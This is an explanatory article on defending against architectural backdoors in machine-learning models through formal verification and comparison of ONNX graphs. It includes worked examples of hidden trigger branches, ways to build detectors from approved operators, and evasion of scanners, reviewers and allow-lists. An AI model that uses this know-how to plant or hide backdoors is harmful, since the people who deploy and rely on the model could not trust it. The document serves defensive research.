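# Formal verification of the structure of machine-learning models as a defence against attacks

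## What is a model's structure, and what does it mean to verify it?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets an exactly stated requirement. Engineers have long used it successfully on conventionally designed systems. Verification of neural networks is newer, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as an open problem. Researchers have nonetheless proposed formal verification as a defence against attacks in which someone changes a machine-learning model itself before its owner deploys it. The change may consist of a few extra operations that do nothing until the input contains a particular pattern or meets a particular condition, called the trigger, which the attacker knows. An architectural backdoor is hidden behaviour that comes from how the model is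 built, so it need not depend on anything the model learned.

Whether a proof can rule out such a backdoor depends on what counts as the model's structure and what the proof is about. Both are easier to see in a network small enough to check by hand.

### A network with two inputs

The network takes two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, computes $2x_1 - x_2 + 1$, and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. Machine-learning engineers call that last operation a ReLU (rectified linear unit). As a list of operations, the network looks like this:

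```
Input:      x  (two numbers)
Constants:  a = (2, -1),  c = 1

r = MatMul(x, a)
s = Add(r, c)
y = Relu(s)

Output:     y
```

On the input (1, 0) the output is 3. On (0, 3) the linear step gives −2, so the output is 0.

Each of the three operations is a node, and an edge joins a node that produces a value to each later node that uses it. The nodes and edges form the computational graph that the model executes. The model's structure, or architecture, consists of a MatMul, an Add and a Relu, connected in that order. Its weights are the numbers 2, −1 and 1, which would normally come from training. A large language model has far more operations and weights, but the same distinction between structure and weights applies.

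The listing is close to the notation of ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a common format for exchanging such graphs. The ONNX specification forbids cycles and requires the nodes to be ordered so that each uses only values that already exist. The same file stores the graph and the learned weights, so Microsoft's documentation describes it as self-contained.

In a real file, structure and weights are less clearly separated. ONNX can store learned weights and other constants in the same list, so a number that an attacker wants to compare inputs with may look like a weight. If an entry in that list shares its name with one of the graph's inputs, its value is only a default, which the software running the model may let a caller override. The standard operator If contains two complete graphs and runs one of them depending on a condition, so a list of the top-level nodes can omit much of the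 structure. ONNX also lets anyone add custom operators, whose behaviour must be defined outside the standard.

Verification tools still build this distinction into their language. VNN-LIB is the standard notation for writing queries for neural-network verifiers. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines it so that a query about two networks can declare them "equal", meaning the same model file, or "isomorphic", meaning the same graph with possibly different weights. Changing the 2 in the small network to 20 produces a network that is isomorphic to the old one but not equal to it.

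### From source code to hardware

A developer writes the model's architecture in source code, usually in a framework such as PyTorch, or lets an automated search program choose it. Training then sets the weights. An export tool translates the trained model into a format such as ONNX, and a compiler turns that into instructions for a particular chip. ONNX is an intermediate representation, meaning a form between the source code and the machine code that runs, and a model can pass through more than one. The deployed model is the model as particular software computes it on particular hardware, with finite-precision arithmetic.

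| Stage | Form of the model | Who could alter it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design | Source code for the architecture | An insider, a contributor to shared code, someone who tampers with the search program |
| Training | Architecture plus weights | Whoever supplies or orders the data, or runs the training |
| Export and distribution | A graph file with weights | The maker of the export tool, a third party who converts the model and re-uploads it |
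| Compilation | Intermediate representations, then machine code | Whoever controls the compiler or its libraries of operations |
| Execution | The deployed model | The hosting provider, someone who tampers with the chip |

Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, a survey from the Alan Turing Institute, identify three points on this path where a structural backdoor can enter: the architecture code, the automated search, and the compiler or export tool. They also list malicious logic in the accelerator chip, which an analysis of the software cannot reveal.

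The points are probably not equally exposed. Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, think that code review and similar routines may deter a rogue employee at a leading laboratory. They see the main risk further downstream, where third parties convert models to other formats or host fine-tuned versions on public hubs. This is a judgement without measurements behind it, but it fits how people obtain models. Copying is also common at the design stage. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, point out that several different definitions circulate even for standard architectures such as LeNet5 and ResNet. They believe these differences are innocent so far, but a user who copies a definition would still have trouble telling an innocent variant from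 a malicious one.

Software that runs models may also change the graph for legitimate reasons, such as fusing two layers into one for speed. A difference between the graph a developer wrote and the graph that runs is therefore not in itself a sign of attack.

### Tampering with data, weights or structure

An attacker can manipulate the training data without changing the code by adding examples that carry the trigger, often with a false label, so that the model learns the hidden behaviour along with its proper task. Changing only the order of unaltered examples can also work. An attacker who manipulates the weights overwrites learned numbers, for example by changing the 2 to a 20. In a structural attack, the small network's three weights could stay the same while the attacker adds nodes that compare the input with a stored constant and add 100 to the output if the two match.

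The three attacks can produce models that look much the same from outside. Bober-Irizar and colleagues compared the attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. They trained fifty models with each attack and kept the most effective one that still scored at least 75% on clean images.

| Attack | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy with the trigger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81.4% | 77.8% |
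| Poisoned data | 81.2% | 10.1% |
| Edited weights | 77.0% | 19.6% |
| Changed architecture | 80.2% | 10.0% |

With ten classes, random guessing would score 10%. An owner who measured only clean accuracy would have little reason to suspect the poisoned model or the one with the altered architecture. Discarding the weights and training again on clean data removes a backdoor held in the weights but can leave an architectural one working.

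An attacker can also combine methods, for instance by running an automatically designed graph through a tampered compiler. A check for only one kind of manipulation then detects part of the attack at best.

### Proof and testing

To verify anything, one first needs a specification: the exact statement that the verifier has to prove. For neural networks it usually has two parts, a condition $P$ on the input and a condition $Q$ on the output. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write the problem as deciding whether

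$$\forall x:\; P(x) \Rightarrow Q(f(x)),$$

where $f$ is the function that the network computes. For the small network, let $P$ be "both inputs lie between 0 and 1" and $Q$ be "the output is at most 3". The proof takes one line. The term $2x_1$ is at most 2, the term $-x_2$ is at most 0, so the linear step gives at most 3, and the ReLU cannot raise a positive number.

If we tighten $Q$ to "the output is at most 2.9", the specification no longer holds. The input (1, 0) is a counterexample, which is a concrete input that violates the specification. Testing might well fail to find one, since the violating inputs fill a small triangle in the corner of the unit square, with 1/400 of its area. A hundred tests at random points would miss that triangle about 78% of the time. An attacker can make the violating region much smaller. If the added nodes respond only when both inputs match secret values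 to within half a millionth, they respond on about one trillionth of the square. Testing every input is also impractical, even for this network with three weights. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic the unit square contains about $10^{18}$ pairs of inputs, which would take about 36 years to test at a billion tests a second. The one-line proof of the original $Q$ covers all of these pairs, and it would fail if someone had added such a branch anywhere inside the square.

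A verifier is sound if every "proved" answer it gives is true. It is complete if it can prove every true statement of the kind it handles. A verifier can be sound without being complete. Suppose a network computes $y - y$, which is always 0, where $y$ is the output of the small network. A simple verifier that tracks only the range of each value has $y$ between 0 and 3, treats the two copies as unrelated, and concludes that the difference is between −3 and 3. That conclusion is true, so the verifier is sound, but it is incomplete because it cannot prove that the difference is at most 1 and has to answer "unknown".

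The scoring at VNN-COMP, the annual competition for these tools, reflects the field's view that a wrong answer is much worse than no answer. Each instance consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. Under the 2026 rules that Ladner and colleagues describe, a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout or an "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. Because of the time limit, a verifier that is complete in theory may still return nothing useful on a large network.

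Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. The competition does this in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program that executes ONNX models. A "proved" answer is harder to check, so some verifiers also write out their reasoning in a form that a smaller, separate program can check. Cordeiro and colleagues call this output a proof certificate.

The word "certificate" on its own means, more broadly, a proved statement about one particular model, together with its assumptions. The guarantee can depend heavily on those assumptions. For example, Küchler and colleagues certify that a model keeps its users' data apart, but they assume that the server forms and routes its batches of requests correctly and that the compiler translates the graph faithfully. They also exclude timing leaks. They analysed each model at one fixed set of input dimensions, so the proof does not extend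 to other sizes.

People can get the specification itself wrong. In the original VNN-LIB, a user who wanted to prove that something always holds had to write down its negation and ask the solver for an example that satisfies it. For the small network, that means stating that both inputs lie between 0 and 1 and that the output exceeds 3. If the solver answers "unsatisfiable", the output never exceeds 3 for those inputs. Cordeiro and colleagues note that a one-line mathematical statement about a small image classifier becomes a couple of thousand lines in this notation. A mistake in those lines can produce a valid proof of the wrong statement.

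### Four questions behind the word "verified"

Calling a model verified can answer any of at least four questions:

- Does its graph match an approved design?
- Does data flow only where it may?
- Does it behave correctly on a stated set of inputs?
- Is the running model the one that someone checked?

Checking that a model matches its design involves only its structure. The checker compares the exported graph with a reference copy, which Childress and colleagues recommend that developers keep. This would reveal an extra comparison node in the small network, however rare the node's trigger. It would miss a change in the weight from 2 to 20, because the graph would stay the same even though the output on (1, 0) would jump from 3 to 21.

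The question about data flow arises because servers usually process several users' requests together, as a batch. Suppose two users send inputs to the small network and the server stacks them as two rows of a table. MatMul, Add and Relu treat each row separately. If an extra node swaps the two results at the end, each user receives the other's answer, yet the earlier bound still holds because every output for inputs in the unit square is still at most 3. The swap violates non-interference, the property that one party's input has no influence on another party's output. An approved design does not guarantee non-interference; Küchler and colleagues found leaks between users in public models and judged those leaks to be unintended.

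Proofs about behaviour take the form "$P$ implies $Q$" and concern the function that the network computes, whatever its graph looks like. Roy and colleagues deliberately designed VNN-LIB this way, so declaring a network fixes the types and shapes of its inputs and outputs but does not constrain its internal architecture. One advantage is that the same property can be checked after someone re-exports the model. The disadvantage is that a proof can miss a malicious change to the graph. If an attacker adds a branch that fires only when $x_1$ equals 7, the bound on the unit square is still true and provable, because the trigger lies outside the square. A larger input set would help only if someone could state the correct output across it, and for most tasks no such statement exists. For image classifiers, verifiers commonly check only robustness, which requires that small changes to a known image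 barely change the output.

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) formalises the search for a backdoor as deciding whether some trigger works on every input in question, whereas a robustness proof shows only that one given image is safe from every small change. Wurm also treats non-interference as a separate specification, stated over different data, even though an existing tool for comparing two networks could decide it.

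None of these proofs establishes what is running on the server. Cordeiro and colleagues observe that verifiers work on a translation of the network into ONNX, and that most publications assume, without saying so, that the guarantee also holds for the original. ONNX doesn't prescribe how to execute a network, so one implementation may interpret the graph, another may compile it, and a third may build it into hardware. The format also lacks a formal semantics, an exact mathematical definition of what each operation computes. In 2024, Cordeiro and colleagues found that its documentation defined convolution, a basic operation in image models, in a single sentence. An ONNX working group has been developing a formal semantics for part of the format since 2024 but, according to Roy and colleagues, has not announced a release date.

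## Why has formal verification been proposed as a defence?

The case for formal verification is largely an argument by elimination. The usual ways of dealing with a suspect model each leave a gap, and the form in which models run gives some reason to think that proof could fill it. The argument has four premises:

1. Retraining a model replaces its weights but leaves its structure in place.
2. Tests are very unlikely to hit a rare trigger.
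3. Human reviewers and automated scanners overlook altered graphs.
4. The graph that runs at inference, when a trained model answers requests, has simple control flow (few branches and loops), which makes it a good subject for proof.

Even if all four claims are true, they only justify attempting a proof, because a verifier may still run out of time on a large model. The evidence for them is also uneven, with repeated experiments supporting the claim about retraining but only two small studies supporting the one about human reviewers.

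### Retraining leaves the structure in place

Bober-Irizar and colleagues introduced architectural backdoors in a June 2022 preprint, which was published the following year at CVPR, a computer-vision conference. They added a side path with no trainable weights to an image classifier. The path computed a score directly from the input image and added it to the values in the middle of the network. The score was close to zero for ordinary images, but if the image contained a small black-and-white checkerboard, it was large enough to outweigh the network's own values.

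They compared this attack with data poisoning and weight editing in three situations, depending on what the recipient does with the model:

| What the recipient does | Poisoned data | Edited weights | Changed architecture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uses the model as delivered | Backdoor works | Backdoor works | Backdoor works |
| Fine-tunes it on new data | Fades gradually | Gone after one pass through the data | Persists |
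| Resets all weights and trains from scratch | Gone | Gone | Persists |

In the fine-tuning test, the attacker supplied a classifier for German traffic signs and the user trained it further on a smaller set of Belgian ones. In the retraining test, the attacker trained a standard image network called VGG-11 on CIFAR-10. The defender kept the code, reset every weight to a random value and trained the network to recognise faces. Bober-Irizar and colleagues report that the trigger then had no more effect on networks that had carried a data or weight backdoor than on a network nobody had attacked. In networks with the changed architecture, the trigger cut accuracy to the level of random guessing, and the example model labelled every face as Will Smith. The researchers trained each kind of model fifty times on each of three datasets and saw the same pattern.

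The changed architecture somewhat reduced accuracy on clean images, which might make an owner suspicious. In *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) built twelve kinds of backdoor that avoid this loss, using trigger detectors that can output exactly zero unless the trigger is present. They trained each model alongside a clean version with the same random seed. The learned weights were identical bit for bit, because the trigger never occurred in the training data and so the extra nodes never affected training. All twelve backdoors responded to the trigger every time. They slowed the models by a median of 5.4% and added a median of nine lines of code.

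There is a mathematical argument that one construction works whatever the weights are. The construction sets the output to zero when the trigger is present, which also blocks the signal the network would learn from. Training on examples that contain the trigger can't remove the construction for this reason.

These experiments used fairly small image networks, and the defender always reused the attacker's code. A defender who rewrote the architecture from a published description would have left out the side path. Structural weaknesses also do not always survive further training. When Bober-Irizar and colleagues used an automated search program to find backdoored designs, fine-tuning undid the backdoors within a few passes through the data, unless the trigger used pixel values that real images cannot contain.

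### What a surviving backdoor needs

From their successes and failures, Bober-Irizar and colleagues derived three requirements, which also tell a defender what to look for.

The backdoor needs a path from the input through the detector towards the output. Retraining changes how the internal layers represent an image, so an attacker who doesn't know the future weights cannot design a detector that recognises a trigger in those layers. The detector also has to work without trained weights. To force one particular wrong answer, an attacker must treat one class differently from the others, but ordinary output layers treat all classes alike. Bober-Irizar and colleagues built a version that produced the chosen class every time after retraining, but it needed an unusual output layer that a reviewer would spot more easily.

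They suggest that a defender could reject any architecture with such a path from input to output. The defender could also compute the range of each value in the graph, as in the earlier $y - y$ example, and look for components whose outputs always stay between the same constants. They add that this would not be easy to do by hand or by eye in networks designed by automated search, which are already irregular.

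The first requirement turned out to be too narrow. Langford and colleagues point out that a detector can read any representation that the attacker can interpret without knowing the weights. These include the raw input, the classifier's final scores and the output of any pre-trained part that the user leaves frozen. One of their backdoors read only the final scores, so a search for extra paths from the raw input would have missed it. A typical network still has only a few such representations, so a defender can trace the data from each one and check that nothing interferes on the way to the trainable layers.

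All of this applies to an attacker who acts before training. Someone who alters a finished ONNX file already knows the weights and could attach a detector to any internal layer, so most of the structural clues disappear. Küchler and colleagues consider such downstream tampering the main risk. Retraining is also much less relevant in this case, because a person who downloads a converted model and runs it unchanged never retrains it.

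### Testing for a rare trigger

Suppose a hidden branch fires only when 64 particular bits of the input have one exact setting. That is a small pattern: a colour image usually stores 24 bits per pixel, so three pixels hold more than enough. A tester who tries a million random inputs hits the pattern with probability

$$1-\left(1-2^{-64}\right)^{10^6} \approx \frac{10^6}{2^{64}} \approx 5.4\times 10^{-14},$$

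or about one in 18 trillion.

A competent tester, though, would search for triggers systematically rather than guess at random. One method, trigger inversion, looks for the smallest change that pushes many different inputs towards the same wrong answer. According to Childress and colleagues, this works for simple triggers in image classifiers but has trouble with triggers that combine several conditions. They also describe a newer method, DeBackdoor, that needs very little clean data and detected backdoors almost perfectly in its published experiments. It searches among plausible kinds of trigger, such as patches and blended patterns, so its success depends on the attacker having chosen one of those. Such searches also work best when the output shifts a little as the input gets closer to the trigger, which does not happen if the part of the model that detects the trigger stays at zero until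 the whole pattern matches.

Attackers can't always use an exact pattern. Langford and colleagues describe a driver who wants a camera on a private road to misread a number plate whenever a certain sticker is next to it. The camera will see the sticker at different angles and in different light, so the detector has to accept many variants. Each variant gives a tester another chance to find the detector. The calculation above applies to an attacker who controls the input exactly, for instance by uploading a file.

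### Reviewers, language models and scanners

Langford and colleagues also tested whether people could find the backdoors by reading code. They recruited 11 people from a university computer science department: five undergraduates, one graduate and five PhD candidates.

In the first part, the participants didn't know that backdoors were involved. They read pairs of model definitions, with a minute for each, and chose the one they preferred. They chose the backdoored model in 12 of the 36 comparisons that included one. Their reasons mostly concerned simplicity, coding style and familiarity.

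In the second part, the participants knew that a model might contain a backdoor and had two minutes to find it. They succeeded in 11 of 30 cases, or 37%. (The paper's text also gives a count of 10 out of 55, which includes 25 viewings of clean models.) Success ranged from four out of five for one network to one out of eight for the network whose backdoor read only the final scores. Only one participant in six identified a backdoor that relied on look-alike letters from other alphabets, even though the code editor displayed a warning about those letters. When the model was clean, participants suspected some harmless part of it in 10 of 25 cases. The most common false suspicion was of standard code for downloading pre-trained weights.

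Langford and colleagues regard these results as anecdotal because the sample was too small for statistical inference. Childress and colleagues cite the version of this study published at a security conference in 2025 and describe the participants as "professional reviewers", which is hard to reconcile with the students in the 2024 preprint. Two minutes is also much less time than a serious audit would take.

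A newer study, *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026), had similar results. Its 14 participants compared clean and backdoored implementations of two models that process both images and text. Before any warning, eight preferred the backdoored version of the first model and ten preferred that of the second. After a warning, one participant found the backdoor in the first model and nobody found the one in the second. With only 25 people across both studies, the exact rates mean little, but an ordinary developer reading the code quickly will probably often miss a well-hidden branch.

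Language models might do better. In January 2024, Langford and colleagues gave their six backdoored architectures to GPT-3.5 and Bard, which were then free chatbots. They tried three prompts, ranging from a general question about anything suspicious to a definition of architectural backdoors with an example. GPT-3.5 noticed only the look-alike letters, which it took for a possible typo. Bard identified about half of the backdoors with the simpler prompts but often flagged harmless components too. Langford and colleagues write in their abstract that language models outperform humans at this task, but only Bard did. They also tested no clean models, so they could not measure how often the chatbots would raise false alarms on them.

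Both chatbots are now obsolete, and current models may well be much better reviewers. This could become the weakest part of the case for formal verification, because an inexpensive reviewer that caught nearly everything would reduce the need for a proof. Unlike a proof from a sound verifier, however, a reviewer's failure to find a backdoor would still not establish that there is none.

Conventional tools can miss architectural backdoors or make harmless structures look like them. Langford and colleagues note that torchviz, a program for drawing computational graphs, shows only components with trainable parameters, so it leaves out most architectural backdoors. In more complete drawings, part of the graph of YOLOv5, a harmless and widely used object detector, looks much like a backdoor. Childress and colleagues explain that tools that look for unusual activity inside the network fail because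 a dormant branch produces none on clean data.

### Why a graph lends itself to proof

An ONNX graph has no cycles and runs its operations in a fixed order, apart from special cases such as conditional and custom operators, so a verifier can go through the nodes one by one and work out what each value depends on. An ordinary program is harder to analyse this way because it can repeat a loop an unpredictable number of times, change its own data structures and load more code while it runs. Langford and colleagues assume that the attacker is restricted too, and has to build the backdoor out of common machine-learning components, because people often distribute models in forms that cannot run arbitrary code.

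However, a model with simple control flow can still behave in complex ways. Langford and colleagues show that a few standard operators are enough to build a NAND gate, a logic element that can be combined with copies of itself to compute any Boolean function (any rule that turns a list of yes-or-no inputs into a yes or no). Their automated search found 1,067 exact ways to build the gate with four operations, and another 7,709 that were nearly exact. The count grows exponentially with the number of operations, so no scanner could keep a complete list of forbidden patterns.

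This result supports the case for verification, because a proof that some value never influences the output, or that the output always stays within certain limits, covers every construction, whichever operators the attacker picked. But if a graph can hold any logic circuit, some graphs will be very hard to analyse, even though each node runs only once.

Langford and colleagues argue that the only way to truly trust a model is full provenance, a reliable record of where every part of it came from, since an attacker with access to any stage of the supply chain could add a backdoor. They do not conclude that formal verification is the answer. They also recommend some less demanding measures. Developers can inspect the compiled graph after all optimisations, ban chains of operations that have no trainable weights, apart from an approved list, and put small trainable layers before and after the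 model, which distort the trigger before the detector sees it. In their tests, the added layers disrupted the backdoors with only a minor loss of accuracy. However, the hidden branch stays in the model, and nobody then knows which inputs would activate it.

### How common are architectural backdoors?

The case for verification also depends on the threat being serious enough to justify the effort, and there is little public evidence that it is. Childress and colleagues rely mainly on figures from Protect AI, a security company whose Guardian scanner checks models on Hugging Face, a public hub for sharing them. In its first six months, Guardian examined 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and reported about 352,000 issues in 51,700 models.

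The total includes every kind of issue that the scanner flags as unsafe or suspicious. In their introduction, Childress and colleagues link the whole total to backdoor-like subgraphs, but they later say that Protect AI's detectors for architectural backdoors produced only some of the findings. Elsewhere they mention 57 suspect ONNX graphs, which would be about one for every 900 flagged models if that number comes from the same scan.

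Childress and colleagues are also inconsistent about whether these cases are confirmed. They call them the first confirmed examples found in the wild in one passage, but elsewhere classify them as suspicious but unconfirmed, because no public analysis had shown that anyone could activate the dormant branches. The more cautious description is more convincing because they give a reason for it, and because the scanner's label for one of the files, a model called SoccerTwos, begins with the word "suspicious".

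Their other examples don't settle the matter. Attackers hijacked a software dependency of PyTorch in December 2022, and malware turned up in models on Hugging Face in February 2024. Both incidents show that people can tamper with the supply chain, but neither involved a hidden branch in a model's graph. Another example is a collection of structurally backdoored models that the organisers of TrojAI, a US government research programme, built to test detectors.

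A low count from a scanner is weak evidence in either direction, because Guardian probably misses the best-hidden backdoors and may flag harmless graphs that look odd. As of July 2025, when Childress and colleagues published their survey, the case for verification rested on demonstrations of what an attacker could do, and no attack of this kind had been publicly confirmed.

### The Turing Institute's proposal

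Childress and colleagues list formal verification as one of four families of detection methods, alongside graph inspection, tests that search for triggers, and tools that explain a model's decisions. They suggest using solvers such as Reluplex and its successor Marabou, which can analyse all the inputs in a set at once. The solver would check whether any input almost identical to a normal one switches on the hidden branch. "Almost identical" could mean that no pixel changes by more than a tiny amount, or that the total change across all pixels is tiny. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the model is safe within that distance of the normal input. If one does exist, the solver can return it as a counterexample, which gives the defender a trigger.

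This formulation has a serious weakness as a defence against architectural backdoors, because an attacker can choose a trigger that changes the image by more than a tiny amount. The checkerboard in the original attack covers nine pixels, and on a mid-grey part of an image it changes each of them by about half the full range of brightness. A proof limited to tiny changes per pixel would therefore not cover the first published architectural backdoor. The defender must also know which branch to check. Otherwise, the solver can only check whether the model's answer changes.

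Childress and colleagues list several limitations. The guarantee holds only within the chosen set of inputs. The method can miss triggers that combine several conditions or that lie in an image's frequencies instead of in particular pixels. Existing verifiers cannot handle the largest models. A proof about the original graph no longer applies if a compiler or export tool later changes the graph.

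Childress and colleagues nevertheless think that partial proofs are useful. One could divide a network into blocks, prove something about each and combine the results. Each step of compilation could also produce a proof that it added nothing, for which they cite the Batch Isolation Checker, which Küchler and colleagues used for their certificates. For practical use, Childress and colleagues recommend combining methods, starting with the least demanding, the comparison with a reference graph described earlier.

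## Can one prove that a model's graph matches an approved design?

If an approved design exists, a program can prove that a model's graph matches it by comparing the two directly. The graph is finite, so the program can check every node and edge. It does not need to search through inputs, so the rarity of a trigger makes no difference. The work grows with the number of operations, not the number of weights, so the method suits models far too large for a solver.

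### Comparing two graphs

Suppose the small network with two inputs is the approved design, and a supplier delivers this file:

```
Input:      x  (two numbers)
Constants:  a, c, d, k, h

n1 = MatMul(x, a)
n2 = Add(n1, c)
n3 = MatMul(x, d)
n4 = Equal(n3, k)
n5 = Relu(n2)
n6 = Where(n4, h, n5)

Output:     n6
```

The Where operator returns its second argument if the first is true, and its third otherwise. The constants $a$ and $c$ are the old weights, while $d = (1, 0)$, $k = 7$ and $h = 100$ are new. So n3 is $x_1$, and the output is 100 whenever $x_1$ equals 7. On every other input, the file gives the same answer as the approved network.

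The checking program first parses the file into nodes, constants, inputs and outputs. This takes some care because ONNX allows graphs inside graphs. According to the ONNX specification, a node in an inner graph can use a value from the outer graph by naming it. An If node could therefore read $x$ without listing it as an input, and a parser that recorded only listed inputs would miss that edge. A file can also define its own functions, which the program has to expand, and can keep large constants in separate files.

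The next check covers types and shapes. *TorchLean* (2026), a formalisation of neural networks in the proof assistant Lean, lists wrong shapes, unintended broadcasting (stretching a smaller array to fit a larger one) and type conversions among the ordinary causes of failure in deep learning. If the small network handles three requests at once, `MatMul(x, a)` produces a column of three numbers, and Add adds the single number $c$ to each. If $c$ were a row of three numbers, Add would produce a table of nine. The delivered file has no type or shape errors. For example, Equal produces the true-or-false value that Where requires. Real files may give the program less information, because ONNX lets them leave input sizes open and omit the shapes of intermediate values.

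The program then compares the operators with a list of permitted ones. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), which describes a verification tool, counts 193 operators in ONNX. The list for the small network contains only MatMul, Add and Relu, so Equal and Where fail the check. Each entry needs a namespace and a version as well as a name, since anyone can publish a custom operator called Relu. Childress and colleagues recommend such lists partly because of an attack on the TensorFlow framework, in which researchers used its export functions to put shell commands into a saved model. The commands ran when someone loaded the file. An allow-list that excludes the operators that make this possible stops the attack if the check happens before loading.

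The most important step is to match the nodes and edges with those of the reference. Names are no help, because ONNX treats node names as optional and purely diagnostic, and an export tool may change them. Instead, the program can walk backwards from the output. In the reference, a Relu produces the output, but in the delivered file a Where does, so the graphs differ. To explain the difference, the program looks for the part that they share. Both n1 and n3 multiply $x$ by a constant of the same shape, so either could be the original MatMul until the program sees that only n1 feeds an Add. The final report looks like this:

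```
Matched:    n1, n2, n5  (the approved MatMul, Add, Relu)
Added:      n3 (MatMul), n4 (Equal), n6 (Where)
            constants d, k, h
Changed:    output comes from Where instead of Relu
New path:   x -> n3 -> n4 -> n6 -> output
```

Tracing the graph backwards from the output misses nodes that have no path to it, so the program has to list those separately. They can't affect the output, but someone should still explain why they are in the file.

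### The exact guarantee

If the comparison succeeds, the program has found a one-to-one mapping $\varphi$ from the nodes of the file to the nodes of the reference such that, for every node $n$ and every input position $i$,

$$\mathrm{op}(\varphi(n)) = \mathrm{op}(n) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{in}_i(\varphi(n)) = \varphi(\mathrm{in}_i(n)).$$

Here $\mathrm{op}(n)$ is the operator of node $n$, with its namespace, version and settings, and $\mathrm{in}_i(n)$ is the source of the node's $i$-th input. The mapping $\varphi$ also pairs the constants, inputs and outputs of the two graphs, which must agree in type and shape. These conditions mean that the file has the approved structure, and $\varphi$ serves as a proof certificate.

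The definition allows constants to take any value, which is too permissive for untrained constants. For example, an approved language model might contain an Equal node that compares each token (a word or piece of a word, stored as a number) with 0, the code for padding. An attacker could replace the 0 with the code for a rare word, and the structure would still match. The reference therefore has to fix the values of all untrained constants and leave only the trained weights free. An automatic rule for separating the two may fail, because ONNX files can store trained coefficients in a node's settings as well as in the list of constants.

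### What the standard ONNX checker validates

ONNX's `check_model` function tests whether a model file is well formed, so a pass doesn't show that the model is safe. *Create error codes and reference pages for checker errors*, a 2024 entry in ONNX's issue tracker that its contributors drafted partly with ChatGPT, lists the kinds of error the function looks for, including duplicate names, nodes in the wrong order, operators that don't exist in the declared version, and external data outside the model's own directory.

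ONNX's source code shows that the checker infers and compares shapes only if the caller requests a full check, and examines custom operators only if the caller sets another option. The security assurance case that ONNX (2026) updated in August describes the checker as a best-effort tool and warns that a validated model may still contain nodes that break the specification. Loading a model doesn't run the checker, and the loader keeps fields it doesn't recognise.

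The six-node file above would pass `check_model`, because all its names, types and operators are legal. The function has no approved design to compare a file with, so it cannot distinguish an unexpected path from an intended one.

### Where the reference comes from

A developer who exports a model can keep a copy of the intended graph, but someone who downloads a model usually has no such copy. They could build the architecture from a published description and export it themselves, but published definitions differ even for standard networks. If a third party has converted a model to another format, the user could convert the original again and compare the results, but they would then have their own conversion and no longer need the third party's.

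Without an approved design to compare against, a program can only look for suspicious structures in the graph. Protect AI's *Understanding Model Threats* describes an architectural backdoor as typically a parallel path from the model's input to its output. The six-node file fits that description, but so do many harmless networks, such as the ResNet family, which relies on connections that skip layers. Protect AI also suggests viewing the graph in Netron, a free program that draws it. This would work well for six nodes but probably much less well for several thousand.

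A compromised reference is worse than none, because the comparison succeeds and falsely reassures the people relying on it. The exported graph will match the reference if an insider adds a backdoor branch to the source code before anyone approves it, or if a tampered export tool produces both the reference and the delivered file. Childress and colleagues note that rebuilding from source doesn't help when the whole toolchain is compromised, since the rebuild adds the backdoor again. Graph comparison is most useful when the approved design is clean and someone adds a branch later, during export or redistribution. Childress and colleagues also note that developers rarely recheck the deployed model against the one they validated.

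### Legitimate changes to the graph

Optimisation tools often merge a MatMul and the Add after it into a single Gemm operator. If a tool does this to the small network, the comparison reports two nodes removed and one added, although the function is the same. A large model may produce hundreds of such differences with every release, and a reviewer will probably stop reading them.

A team can compare the graphs before optimisation, but this leaves the optimiser unchecked. It can also keep a list of permitted rewrites and apply them to the reference first, so that only unexplained differences remain. This works best if the tools are deterministic, so that the same source and the same tool version always produce the same graph. Eclipse Aidge, a toolchain for running models on small devices, takes a related approach. DATE's *Performance first, trust later*, the summary of a talk at a 2026 conference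 on electronic design, says that Aidge uses explicit intermediate representations and controlled transformations so that engineers can trace a deployed model back to the trained one. The most general solution would be to prove that the two graphs compute the same function, but this is much harder.

### Approved parts with harmful effects

An allow-list restricts which operators a graph may contain, but it says little about what they do together. Langford and colleagues' logic gates, built from standard operators, already suggest as much, and the small network's own three operators are enough to show it. Consider the function

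$$b(t) = \mathrm{ReLU}(t-6) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t-7) + \mathrm{ReLU}(t-8).$$

This function is 0 up to $t = 6$, rises to 1 at $t = 7$, falls back to 0 at $t = 8$ and stays there. Larger weights can make the bump arbitrarily narrow. Applied to $x_1$, the function does nearly the same job as the Equal node, and it needs only MatMul, Add and Relu.

If an attacker adds these operations to the small network as extra nodes, the allow-list accepts them but the comparison with the reference reveals them. Suppose instead that the approved design is a larger network with a hidden layer (a MatMul, an Add and a Relu, followed by another MatMul). Each number the Relu produces is one unit of that layer. An attacker who can spare three units can store the whole bump in the weights, and the file then passes both checks. A hash of the approved weights would expose a later substitution, but not weights that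 were already malicious when approved.

A complete comparison with a clean reference would list every added part of a model, however harmless it looked. Childress and colleagues write in their survey that graph comparison often fails against triggers spread over many parts of a model because each part looks harmless, but that reason would not apply to a complete comparison. Comparison does fail against TrojanNet, one of their examples, because it hides a second model in rearranged weights without changing the graph.

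### Why operators need exact definitions

Even with trusted weights, a matching graph supports conclusions about behaviour only if each operator has one meaning. The comparison shows that both files contain, for example, a Reshape at the same point, but not how the server's software executes it. If the auditor's software interprets an operator differently from the server's, the same approved file computes two different functions. In April 2024, ONNX users reported that the definition of Reshape was unclear for empty arrays when one setting was absent, and that ONNX's own reference implementation of an operator called ReduceSumSquare did not match the specification. Such cases are rare, but an attacker can look for them.

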